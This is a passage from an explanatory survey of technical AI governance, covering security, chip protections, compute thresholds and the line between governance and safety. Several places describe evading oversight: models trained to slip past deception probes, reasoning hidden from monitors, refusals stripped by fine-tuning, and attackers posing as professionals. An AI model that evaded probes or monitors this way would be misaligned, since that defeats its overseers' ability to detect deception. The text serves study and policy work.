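Seth and Sankarapu also propose that outside evaluators examine a model's internals as part of existing voluntary testing. Evaluators would use a *linear probe*, a simple classifier used to detect a trait from the model's internal activity. They would also alter parts of that activity to see whether the behaviour changes, and compare the model before and after safety training. They would repeat the developer's analyses inside a trusted execution environment, within a fixed compute budget, and publish the results even if unfavourable. In one experiment Seth and Sankarapu cite, probes caught 95 to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones.

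A probe can find only what its makers trained it to recognise, however, so a negative result raises the same difficulty as a clean behavioural test. A developer might also train a model to satisfy the probe. Seth and Sankarapu consider the strongest objection to their proposal to be that it could replace one kind of fragile assurance with another, so they want several kinds of internal evidence to agree. They would have governments narrow the claims that developers must support if evaluators can't reliably reproduce that evidence.

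## Security

Even if an auditor verifies every claim a developer makes about its model, the audit gives no control over a stolen copy. Reuel and Bucknall define security as both keeping unauthorized people out of AI systems and infrastructure and preventing malicious use.

The surveys treat security as part of governance because weak security lets people get around the rules. If a law required developers to make their models refuse to help with biological weapons, a developer could comply fully, but a thief with the weights could strip out the refusals and run the model anywhere. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos calls safeguards "effectively meaningless" once users have a model's weights. This applies whether they downloaded the weights legally or stole them.

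Reuel and Bucknall acknowledge that security overlaps with AI safety. The overlap is greatest for unlearning, modification-resistant models and misuse detection. Their other problem areas involve protecting infrastructure or determining who controls a model, and they mostly concern human intruders, not AI systems that exceed their own limits.

### Stolen weights and leaked data

A trillion weights stored at one byte each fit on a one-terabyte drive, so a stolen model is easy to carry away. In 2024 a report by the research organisation RAND examined how to protect weights against attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states. The report identified 38 kinds of attack and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

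The levels have since become more concrete. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls against organised cybercrime and insiders, and estimates that a company could adopt them within 6 to 12 months. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard that could plausibly stop the most capable states. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) claims that companies could build SL5 facilities now with proven technology, but these would only run finished models. Protecting weights during training is probably harder, because engineers keep changing the software.

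The newsletter *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts leading developers at roughly SL3, which would leave them exposed to attacks by states. Outsiders can't easily check this, since companies keep most details of their security confidential. In an earlier version of its safety policy, Anthropic promised protection against theft by states at a later stage, but the commentary *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* found the promise unconvincing without a fuller plan. An inspector can at least compare a company's practice with a published list of controls.

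Competitors can also steal the knowledge of how to train a good model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* identifies 44 kinds of attack on such know-how. Its main remedy is compartmentalization, which limits employees to the knowledge their own work requires. This is hard to enforce because employees can carry ideas out in their memory.

Researchers have extracted large amounts of training data word for word from finished models, and removing duplicate documents before training may reduce this only slightly. Developers can also block answers that match the training data, but a filter for exact matches would miss paraphrases. If a model had memorised the sentence "Ms Hall began treatment for HIV in March" from a clinic's letters, the filter would block that sentence but not "Since March, Ms Hall has been receiving HIV treatment".

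Reuel and Bucknall also describe a "privacy onion effect", in which protecting some documents exposes others that were previously safe. For example, a clinic that protected its 1,000 most exposed patients would have to test the rest again. Reuel and Bucknall found hardly any published work on detecting attempts to extract data.

### Protecting the chips

Trusted execution environments (TEEs) are common on ordinary processors but new on AI chips. When Reuel and Bucknall wrote, independent researchers had barely tested TEEs on AI chips, and tests of those on ordinary processors had found many weaknesses. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reported that Nvidia's H100 protects data travelling between the chip and the main processor, but not data in the chip's own memory or on its direct links to other H100s. The newer B100 adds both protections. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) is a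 detailed security review of Nvidia's system.

The slowdown from confidential computing has become fairly small. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports tests on a machine with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. Turning on the protection slowed inference by about 1 to 3% and training by 10 to 13%, although the slowdown reached 30 to 40% when the software was badly configured. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which may have an interest in low figures. They didn't test whether the protection would withstand an attack, or how much it slows several machines working together, as training the largest models requires.

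A TEE's protection also depends on nobody having tampered with the chip. Engineers can build an enclosure that shows visible damage if someone opens it, or one that responds to tampering by erasing the chip's secrets or destroying the chip. In one design, an electric current runs through the enclosure, and breaking the circuit triggers the response. AI chips are awkward to enclose because their cooling and fast connections to other chips have to pass through the enclosure. False alarms could also be expensive. If there were one false alarm per 1,000 chips each year, an operator with 100,000 self-destructing chips would lose 100 a year.

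Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that governance needs hardware that reveals tampering, as nuclear inspectors' equipment does, rather than hardware that nobody can break. This makes sense when fear of discovery is enough to deter cheating. For example, if a treaty relied on chips that counted their own computations, a state that opened one would risk exposure at the next inspection. But a thief who has already copied a model's weights has less reason to care whether the tampering is discovered. To protect weights, a chip has to erase its secrets before the thief reaches them, which is harder to guarantee.

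Governments may also want to limit how buyers combine chips, because export bans block harmless uses along with dangerous ones. In 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security asked for technical ways to stop buyers from using large numbers of chips together to train powerful models. One proposal would cap the speed at which chips exchange data. Suppose each chip in a cluster computes for one second per training step and then exchanges 10 gigabytes. At 100 gigabytes a second, the step takes 1.1 seconds. A cap of one gigabyte a second would lengthen it to 11 seconds, but would not slow down someone using a single chip.

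A cap on communication between chips would become less effective as developers found ways to train with less communication. It could also hamper companies that spread a large model over several chips just to run it. Chips could instead certify which others belong to their cluster, but doing this across different kinds of hardware is an open problem. Experts disagree about whether such restrictions would work and whether they would keep customers' computations confidential.

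### When the same chip protects and certifies

Reuel and Bucknall discuss trusted execution environments (TEEs) under both security and verification. Suppose a hospital sends patients' questions to an audited model on a cloud company's chips. Encryption stops the cloud company from reading the questions or copying the model's weights, and the hardware detects changes to the protected memory. These are security functions. The chip also provides a certificate that lets the hospital check that it is getting the audited model, which is a verification function.

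The functions differ in whom they guard against. Encryption protects the developer and the hospital from the cloud company, while the certificate also protects the hospital from a developer that has secretly swapped the model. The hospital would want the certificate even if the model's weights were public. But verification depends on security, because both the certificate and a location check are useless once someone has extracted the chip's secret key.

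### Sharing control of a model

*Shared model governance* means distributing control of a model so that training or running it is technically impossible unless the parties cooperate. For example, three governments might pay for a model together and agree that none may train or run it without the others' consent. If they relied on the agreement alone, any government with a complete copy could still train or run the model by itself.

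In *model splitting*, each party holds some of the model's weights. *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) describes a network in which Alice holds the first layer and Bob holds the rest. In each training step, Alice runs the data through her layer and sends the result to Bob. He finishes the calculation, measures the error and sends back what Alice needs to correct her layer. They also have to cooperate to use the model.

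If Alice and Bob each hold some of a model's layers, Alice could try to rebuild Bob's by training replacements, so the protection depends on how much that would cost. Martic and colleagues measure this as a fraction of the original training cost. If the fraction is 0.1 and the model cost $100 million to train, Alice would need $10 million. Martic and colleagues also erased parts of image-recognition and game-playing systems and retrained them. The game-playing systems were harder to restore, and the difficulty depended more on the type and position of the missing part than on its size.

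Networks with shortcuts that carry information past some layers were easier to restore than those without. This is a bad sign for language models, which normally have such shortcuts, but Martic and colleagues did not test any language models. Their estimates are upper limits, since a defector might find a faster way to retrain.

*Secure multi-party computation* (MPC) splits a model among several parties so that no party gets a readable piece. Suppose one weight is 7, and all calculations keep only the last two digits. Alice receives a random number, 62, as her share, and Bob receives 45, because 62 + 45 = 107, which ends in 07. Alice learns nothing from her 62, since Bob's share could be any number from 0 to 99. If they also hold 30 and 82 as shares of a second secret, 12, they can add the two secrets without revealing them. Alice adds her shares to get 92, and Bob adds his to get 127, or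 27. Their results add up to 119, or 19, which is 7 + 12.

Multiplication is harder because, as *Multi-party computation enables secure polynomial control based solely on secret-sharing* (2021) explains, it requires combining shares that the parties must not show each other. In a standard solution, Alice and Bob start with shares of two random numbers that neither of them knows, such as 3 and 5, and of their product, 15. To multiply the secret numbers 7 and 12, they reveal only the differences 7 − 3 = 4 and 12 − 5 = 7, which disclose nothing about the secrets because 3 and 5 are random. The answer is 4 × 7 + 4 × 5 + 7 × 3 + 15 = 84, and each party can compute its own share of it. In this simple form, every multiplication requires an exchange of messages and new random numbers, and a language model performs billions of multiplications for each word.

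Requiring every government's shares also means that nobody can use the model if one government loses its shares or withdraws. Shamir's secret sharing, which *FLSSM* (2025) describes, allows a lower threshold. To let any two of three governments recover the secret number 7, someone draws the line *y* = 7 + 4*x* and gives each government one of its heights at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 11, 15 and 19. Any two points determine the line and therefore the secret, which is its height at *x* = 0. One point is compatible with every possible secret. The threshold is a political choice, because a threshold of two lets two governments run the model against the third's wishes.

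*Homomorphic encryption* lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. One government could run the encrypted model on its own machines, but the answer would stay unreadable until all three governments had applied their keys. The calculations gradually add noise to the encrypted numbers, and removing it is slow.

Reuel and Bucknall cite a slowdown of about 100 times for both MPC and homomorphic encryption, based on research up to 2023. For language models, the slowdown is now probably in the thousands. In *Cachemir*, Yu, Soto and colleagues (2026) needed just under 100 seconds per token to run Llama-3-8B, which has 8 billion weights, under homomorphic encryption. If the same hardware could produce 50 tokens a second without encryption, the slowdown is nearly 5,000 times, and a 300-token answer would take about eight hours. *From Models to Services* (2026) describes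 an MPC system that took about five minutes per token for a model with 7 billion weights.

Some designs are much faster. *CipherGenome* (2026) presents an encrypted system for genetic data that completed a task in 5.03 seconds, compared with 1.33 seconds for an unprotected version. Running general language models on encrypted data remains difficult. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026), Fan, Chen and colleagues cut the time to process a 128-token input from 1,652 seconds to 366 on one H100 GPU.

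These homomorphic language-model systems also solve an easier problem than shared control. Yu and Fan's groups encrypt the user's question but leave the weights readable on the server. Shared control would also require encrypting the weights, and multiplying two encrypted numbers takes more computation than multiplying an encrypted number by a readable one. The five-minute MPC figure is for a setting where all parties follow the protocol and don't pool what they learn, but rival governments might not meet those conditions.

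TEEs would be far faster. The three governments could encrypt the model, split the key among themselves, and release their parts only to a chip that had certified it was running an agreed program. That program would not train or run the model without all three signatures. If Asad and Grunseid's measurements applied here, the protection would slow training by 10 to 13%. But the governments would have to trust the chip's manufacturer and whichever of them physically held the chip. China might be unwilling to trust an American chip in an American data centre. In 2025, Reuel and Bucknall described shared governance through TEEs as still hypothetical.

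### The conflict with access

Each person or organisation with access to a system gives intruders another possible way in. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April 2026 an unauthorized group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had restricted who could use the model, and the reported breach involved using it, not stealing its weights.

The security risk that outside evaluators add depends on how many there are. Suppose each person with access has an independent 0.1% chance per year of letting an intruder in. With 1,000 employees, the chance of at least one intrusion in a year is 63.2%. Adding six evaluators would raise it only to 63.5%, while adding 1,000 academics would raise it to 86%.

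The conflict is greater at higher security levels, where a company would restrict its own employees too. The secure data centres RAND describes strictly separate their systems and use devices that let data travel in only one direction. Compartmentalization would be particularly hard to combine with the employee-like access that Anthropic has given METR, because evaluators looking for unexpected problems can't know in advance what information they will need.

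Reuel and Bucknall cite proposals to combine testing inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) with secure multi-party computation. Testing inside a TEE suits tests that evaluators can write in advance, but not investigations in which they read internal messages and interview employees.

Restricting access to models can also weaken defenders. CBS News reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents because the safeguards on closed models had mistaken its work for an attack. In a July 2026 letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued that open-weight models help defenders find vulnerabilities and urged policymakers not to prohibit them. Their argument concerns which models developers should publish, and gives no reason to protect unpublished ones less carefully.

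## Operationalization and ecosystem monitoring

Operationalization means stating an AI developer's duties in terms an engineer can measure. Ecosystem monitoring includes noticing when the industry has changed so much that those measures no longer fit.

Reuel and Bucknall don't divide operationalization or ecosystem monitoring by target, and the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP illustrates why. The threshold measures compute, but the total includes compute used to generate some of the training data. It also serves as a proxy for a model's capabilities, and developers whose models cross it must report incidents after release. Anyone who considered only chips when revising the threshold would probably get the data, capability and reporting aspects wrong.

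### From a policy to a number

Europe's legislators decided that the most advanced general-purpose models should carry extra duties, a political choice that measurement could not settle. To help companies tell whether their models qualify, Article 51 of the AI Act sets a threshold for training compute. A recital, an explanatory passage in the Act, adds that compute used for fine-tuning and generating synthetic data counts towards it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain the most precise part of the rule, including the formulas, exclusions and permitted error. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

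Choosing a threshold can be political. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Act had mentioned models with at least a billion weights, so the Commission looked at how much compute such models usually take to train. Its eight examples range from 600 million to 3.8 billion weights and from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, and the largest model took the least compute.

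An earlier draft suggested a threshold of 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two texts. The Commission raised it tenfold after dropping several examples of models that universities and non-profits had trained purely for research. This may well be sensible, but it was a judgement about who should be subject to the law.

### What training compute stands for

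Regulators use compute as a proxy for risk. Models trained with more compute tend to make fewer prediction errors, and models that make fewer errors tend to be more capable. More capable models are more dangerous when misused, and they attract more users, so their failures affect more people, though every step in this argument has exceptions.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend regulating by training compute for practical reasons. A company can estimate compute before training begins, and a cloud provider can confirm the figure without seeing trade secrets. Large training runs are also expensive, so the thresholds mostly exempt small firms. Tests of a model's abilities would track risk better, but nobody can run them before the model exists. Heim and Koessler therefore want thresholds to trigger closer scrutiny, and they would generally base safeguards on what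 that scrutiny finds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly treats useful thresholds as a compromise between what matters and what regulators can measure.

Training compute is simple to estimate. For each word fragment in its training data, a typical language model performs about two operations per weight to make a prediction and four more to calculate how to adjust the weights. A model with 100 billion weights and 15 trillion fragments of training text therefore takes about 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European threshold of 10^25. But the Commission accepts estimates within 30%, so the true total could be as high as 1.17 × 10^25. Any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25 FLOP leaves it unclear whether the model exceeds the threshold.

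### What to count

| Computation | Does it count towards the EU's 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Main training run and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that the developer keeps private, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merges into this one | Yes |
| Training a larger model that this one learns to imitate (*distillation*) | No |
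| Safety tests and red-teaming | No |
| Experiments that only teach the staff something | No |

Reuel and Bucknall left several of these questions open, along with how to count low-precision arithmetic, which is faster but less exact. The Commission counts every operation equally. This gives companies a rule to follow, but nobody has shown that it tracks risk better than the alternatives.

Distillation leaves the largest gap in how training compute is counted. Suppose a company uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train a large model that it never sells, then 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train a smaller model on the large model's outputs, including the compute used to generate those outputs. Only the 8 × 10^24 FLOP counts towards the smaller model's total. If the company had merged the large model's weights into the smaller one, the large model's compute would have counted too.

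Heim and Koessler would have counted only the compute used in *pre-training*, the main run. They argued that the known relationship between compute and performance concerns pre-training, that companies fine-tune the same model many times, and that fine-tuning usually took only about 1% as much compute. The 1% figure soon became outdated. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to make much better use of *post-training*, the further training after the main run. Post-training compute was growing by an estimated ten times every four months, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. At that rate, it would go from 1% of the main run's compute to matching it in eight months.

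### Smaller models that do better

A small model can beat a large one at a single task. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) gives the example of UniLSeg, a model that outlines objects in images. It can outperform PaliGemma with about a tenth as many weights (170 million). Such cases are a weak objection to thresholds for general-purpose models, because regulators worry about those models' ability to do many things.

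GPT-5 is a harder test because it outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, such as coding, but very likely used less training compute, according to Epoch AI. Each of OpenAI's earlier generations had used about 100 times as much as the one before. Epoch AI explains, in round figures, that if GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train, newer methods could reach the same performance with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. The exact saving is uncertain and depends on the benchmark.

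Ranking the two models by compute would therefore put the weaker one first. A compute threshold can still work as a filter if every worrying model exceeds it. But if a model used 5 × 10^25 FLOP in pre-training, five times the European threshold, and 1% of that in post-training, a developer with the same saving could match it using about 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP, little more than half the threshold. Epoch AI, however, expected developers to use the savings to build better models, and predicted that GPT-6 would take more compute than GPT-4.5.

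The reduction also depended on research that the official count leaves out. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than to develop GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. A developer can therefore lower its counted total by using more compute on uncounted work.

Thresholds also leave a gap around inference, the computation a model uses after training. A model can try a problem many times, or reason at length before answering. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model, o1-mini. A threshold that included inference would depend on how each customer used the model, so a developer couldn't know before release whether the model would exceed it. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, found that the European, American and British threshold regimes all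 ignored inference.

### The thresholds in law

| Rule | Threshold | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP, in guidelines | Technical documents, copyright policy, public summary of training data | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | 10^25 | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents, protect the model | Enforceable since August 2026 |
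| California's SB-53 | 10^26 | Report critical incidents; the largest developers also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Similar to California's | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Notify the government, share the results of red-teaming, report on the security of weights | Revoked in January 2025 |

Models on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The April 2025 version of the survey still describes the American order's reporting duty in the present tense, three months after President Trump revoked the order. California's SB-53 keeps the order's compute threshold but includes later fine-tuning in the total, so California, like the EU, rejected the advice to count only pre-training.

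In Europe the compute threshold creates a presumption, which is close to what Heim and Koessler recommended. A provider can argue that its model is less capable than its compute suggests. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. It could therefore designate a powerful distilled model, but only if somebody notices how powerful the model is.

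A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10^26. Raising the European threshold to the American level would roughly halve the number of models officials supervise. Heim and Koessler give reasons to move the threshold in either direction. Better training methods make a given amount of compute more dangerous, which favours a lower threshold, while evidence that today's large models are fairly harmless would favour a higher one. Officials can use a count of models to estimate their workload, but not to decide which of these reasons is stronger.

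### Standards that someone can check

Reuel and Bucknall found that existing guidance, such as the risk management framework from the US standards agency NIST, offers useful principles but often lacks the detail needed to judge objectively whether a system complies.

Suppose a standard requires hiring software to treat two groups "fairly". A stricter version might forbid a gap of more than two percentage points between the groups' rates of wrongful rejection, but it would also have to specify the sample size. If the software wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants in both groups, and an inspector tests 100 good applicants from each, chance alone will produce a gap above two points more than half the time. With 5,000 from each group, this would happen about once in 1,000 tests. Somebody also has to decide whether wrongful rejection is the right thing to measure.

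The EU's experience supports the survey's concern. Mondaq's *The AI Digital Omnibus* lists the lack of harmonised technical standards among the problems companies faced under the AI Act. In 2026 the EU postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in credit scoring, from August 2026 to December 2027. The delay is meant to have standards ready before enforcement begins, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*.

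The EU did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models. Providers of the most powerful ones must test them with "standardised protocols", although in 2025 the Commission acknowledged that outside evaluators' methods might at first be inconsistent. For now, a voluntary code of practice partly makes up for the lack of consistent methods. Providers can show compliance by following the code, and those that don't follow it must convince the Commission that their own methods are adequate.

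California largely avoids the problem by having large developers write and publish their own frameworks. Officials can then check whether a company followed its framework. But a company with a vague framework has fewer specific commitments to break, and the public has no common measure for comparing developers.

### Corrections after release

Reuel and Bucknall list five ways a developer can respond to a fault discovered in a released model. They take these categories from O'Brien and colleagues, who studied them mainly as a matter of company procedure. If a chatbot turns out to be very good at breaking into computers, for example, the developer could restrict it to approved users, limit how often each person can use it, remove a feature such as running code, forbid certain uses, or shut the model down.

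Each option has technical weaknesses. If an attack succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a limit of 20 attempts a day gives an attacker a 2% chance per day. With 50 accounts the chance rises to 63%, so the limit works only if the provider can recognise that one person owns all the accounts. A ban on particular uses requires software that can tell a criminal from a security researcher who asks the same question. Shutting a model down could break every product that relies on it and would prevent researchers from repeating earlier experiments. None of these measures affects copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

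Approved-user schemes already exist. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos to vetted partners, and Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* describes this as the kind of staged access that European guidance suggests. Anthropic set the limit before any general release, which is much easier than withdrawing a model from millions of users. Even so, an unauthorized group reportedly gained access through a contractor.

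*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the market since August 2026. Officials can now force a correction, but the techniques for making some corrections are still missing. For models released before August 2025, the Commission excuses providers from retraining or unlearning if this is impossible or if recovering information about the training data would be a disproportionate burden, provided that they explain why. In California, the governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, and the later SB-53 has no such requirement.

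### Risks and incidents

Reuel and Bucknall divide ecosystem monitoring into four areas: clarifying risks, predicting developments, assessing environmental effects and mapping supply chains.

For risks, they want more detailed *threat models*, which describe how a harm comes about. Suppose criminals use cloned voices to impersonate managers. Of 1,000 calls, 200 reach an employee who can transfer money, 40 of those employees believe the caller, and the bank lets 30 payments through. Training that halves the number of employees fooled would prevent 15 losses, and so would a bank delay that stops half the payments. A government that considers only the voice software might overlook the bank delay.

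Figures like these should come from real cases. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and the non-profit Partnership on AI both keep databases of AI incidents, which help people find examples and spot new kinds of harm. But the databases rely on public sources such as news articles, so they probably miss many incidents. They also leave out details that investigators need to work out why something failed, such as the model's specifications and safeguards. Officials can't calculate a rate of harm from the databases alone, because the rate also depends on how much AI is used. If recorded incidents double while use of AI triples, the rate per use has fallen by a third, provided that journalists' interest in AI incidents hasn't changed.

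Compulsory reporting could reveal incidents that never reach the news. Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. California allows 15 days, and New York will allow 72 hours. These reports go to officials, so they won't necessarily improve the public databases. The requirements also apply to developers of the largest models, so they may miss harms from other systems, such as an employer's badly designed hiring software.

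### Forecasts, energy and supply chains

Legislators can already use trend data to judge how quickly they need to act. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that abilities that first appear in the most advanced models are likely to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. The EU took about 27 months from the Council's approval of the AI Act to the enforcement of its rules on general-purpose models. A government that starts legislating only after a dangerous ability appears will probably be too late to keep it from becoming widely available.

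However, extrapolation can fail badly. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to follow the pattern of its predecessors, but it used less than GPT-4.5. Measures of ability have also become less reliable, as METR's widely varying estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol showed. Policymakers can still conclude that abilities are rising quickly, but they cannot tell when those abilities will reach a particular level.

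Environmental assessment has a clearer method but lacks data. A training run that uses 10,000 chips for twelve days, with each chip drawing one kilowatt including cooling, takes about 2.9 million kilowatt-hours. On a grid that emits 800 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, this produces about 2,300 tonnes, but on one that emits 40 grams it produces 115. An outsider who knows the number of chips but not their location could therefore be wrong by a factor of 20. Inference is harder to track because it runs on many machines, in changing numbers. A full account would also include water for cooling and the mining of rare earths. The AI Act requires providers to document energy consumption and give the documents to officials on request, but does not require them to publish the documents.

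Supply chain mapping shows who contributed what to a system. If a clinic's chatbot reproduces a page from a novel, a court may need to know whether the fault lies with whoever collected the data, the developer, or the clinic that wrote the instructions. European law requires providers to inform the companies that build on their models, but a map of the whole chain would show more. Under European guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider itself if it uses more than a third of the original's training compute. If three companies modify a model in turn and each uses 30%, all of them might stay below that limit, although together they have used 90% of the original compute.

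### Is monitoring the same kind of capacity?

An inspector can test one model, gain access to it, verify a claim about it or check its security. Monitoring covers many systems over several years and depends on what those inspections find, so it could be mistaken for assessment on a larger scale. The boundary between the two is unclear in Reuel and Bucknall's survey, since they put pre-release estimates of a system's economic impact under monitoring and post-release evaluations of its effects under assessment.

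Ecosystem monitoring is still worth treating as a separate category because it requires comparable measurements, repeated over years by people whose job is not to approve any particular product. A test that is adequate for one model may be useless for tracking a trend if the questions change each time. Operationalization also differs from the other capacities because it produces the definitions that inspectors apply.

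In their summary for interface, a policy institute, Reuel and Bucknall claim that monitoring research has "already proven crucial" for policymakers, but call the use of hardware mechanisms for governance largely unproven.

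## Where technical governance ends and AI safety begins

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to reduce the risks those models pose. One way to comply is to train a model to refuse requests for help with weapons. The engineers who do this would call it AI safety, the technical work of making AI systems safer, or perhaps *alignment*, the part of AI safety that tries to make systems pursue what people intend. But this training also helps the company obey a law, and tools for carrying out rules belong to technical AI governance. Reuel and Bucknall therefore had to decide how to classify such work.

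### The survey's line

They separate the two fields by aim. Technical AI governance, they write, is "not aimed at directly improving the safety of AI systems", so they exclude work that directly improves a system's performance, safety or robustness, although they call it highly relevant to governance. In a footnote they make an exception for measures that support governance, and they concede that security comes closest to AI safety.

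Set out as an argument, their position is roughly this:

1. Technical AI governance is technical work that supports the governing of AI.
2. AI safety research aims directly at making AI systems safer.
3. Work can do either of these without doing the other.
4. So safety research falls outside technical AI governance, except where it also supports governance.

The third premise is sound. A protocol for locating exported chips does not make any model safer, and fixing a fault in an experimental model that a laboratory will never release may not help anyone enforce anything.

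The exception in the conclusion makes the boundary hard to draw. Reuel and Bucknall count ways of complying with a requirement as technical governance, and the law now requires developers, in general terms, to reduce risks. Almost any method that makes a powerful model less dangerous therefore helps developers comply with some rule. If Reuel and Bucknall count all such methods, the boundary excludes very little, and if they count only some, they need a reason not found in the rules.

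Defenders of the line between technical governance and AI safety can reply that it separates work by its purpose, and that one method may serve several purposes. One researcher might develop an algorithm to make a model less dangerous, while another studies the same algorithm to find out whether a regulator could require its use and check the result. This reply works only if the purpose changes the work. If both researchers would run the same experiments and hope for the same outcome, the distinction depends on motives that readers can't see in their papers.

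### Methods the survey includes

Machine unlearning passes this test. Developers often do it by training the model further to make it worse at predicting the unwanted text, while also training it normally on other text to preserve its other abilities. It is hard to remove the right amount, because a model that unlearns too little can still give the same information in other words, and one that unlearns too much also loses harmless knowledge. The model may also still give the information in French after it has stopped doing so in English.

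Reuel and Bucknall ask how to evaluate unlearning, and the answer depends on why the material is being removed. Suppose a court orders a developer to remove a novel from a trained model. The model can continue 30 of 100 test passages word for word, and an otherwise identical model that never saw the novel can continue 2, because reviewers quoted them. The court should want a score of about 2, and has no reason to object if the model can still describe the plot. A safety team removing instructions for a nerve agent wants a score of zero, whichever of a thousand documents the model learned them from. Retraining the model without one chemistry textbook would satisfy a court that had ordered the removal of that book, but would probably be useless to the safety team.

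Models that resist modification are harder to place on one side of the line between technical governance and AI safety. Anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it, often removing its refusals with a small amount of harmful data. Researchers have tried to prevent this by making harmful fine-tuning require far more training, or by making the model bad at learning from harmful data, while still allowing harmless customisation. One approach is to simulate the attack during training. The developer fine-tunes a copy on harmful examples, measures how quickly it learns, and adjusts the original so that the next attempt makes less progress.

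Reuel and Bucknall include this work because it could widen the choice of release policies. A government that now has to either allow or forbid the publication of a model's weights could allow it for models that pass a test of resistance. This purpose gives a reason to fund the work but changes almost nothing in it, because a safety researcher and a government would both measure the cost of the cheapest successful attack. The limits of the defence also matter equally to both. If the attack costs $200 and the defence multiplies that by 100, the $20,000 cost will deter most individuals, but once one group has paid it and posted the altered model, everyone else can get it for free.

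Reuel and Bucknall set aside research on making deployed models more robust to attacks, such as prompts worded to get past a safety filter. They concentrate on detecting attacks as they happen, by screening what users send and what the model answers. Both defences protect users, but detection can also show how often attacks occur, which officials and companies need to know when they decide whether to restrict a model.

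That use requires far more accuracy than blocking. Suppose a service receives 10 million messages a day, of which 1,000 are attacks. A detector that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of everything else raises about 101,000 flags a day, and fewer than one in 100 is a real attack. An official who knew both error rates exactly could calculate the true figure of 1,000 from the number of flags. But if she assumed that the rate of wrongful flags was 1% when it was 1.01%, a difference no user would notice, the official statistic would be more than 2,000 attacks, about double the true figure.

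The survey's case for restricting access to *dual-use* abilities, which have both good and bad uses, is the easiest to accept. For example, finding a flaw in a program helps both people who want to repair it and people who want to exploit it. Developers train models to refuse malicious requests, but attackers get around this by posing as professionals. Reuel and Bucknall suggest detecting every request for the ability, whatever the motive, and then applying a separate check. This might be a classifier for the user's intent, or proof of identity, such as certification as a security expert.

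A criminal and a security expert can send the same words, so knowing who sent a request provides information that no improvement to the model could. Gating access by identity restricts who may use the model without changing its weights. Someone also has to decide which certificates to accept and what happens when a certified expert lends out an account. In 2025 Reuel and Bucknall called such credential schemes hypothetical. Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos to vetted partners is a coarser version, since it controls access to the whole model and not to individual requests.

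Governance and safety goals can conflict in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Reuel and Bucknall include interpretability as a way to improve evaluations, but warn that any interpretation simplifies the system it describes. An auditor might use a linear probe to look for signs of deception, while a safety team might use the same probe during training to penalise the model whenever the probe detects deception. The model could then learn to deceive in ways the probe misses, and the auditor would get clean results from a dishonest model. A rule that reserves some probes for auditors would be a governance measure with no counterpart in safety research, where the aim is to make the model honest.

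Developers already face a similar choice. OpenAI recommends not showing automated graders a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Otherwise, training might teach the model to leave incriminating reasoning out of text that a monitor will later read.

### What the line leaves out

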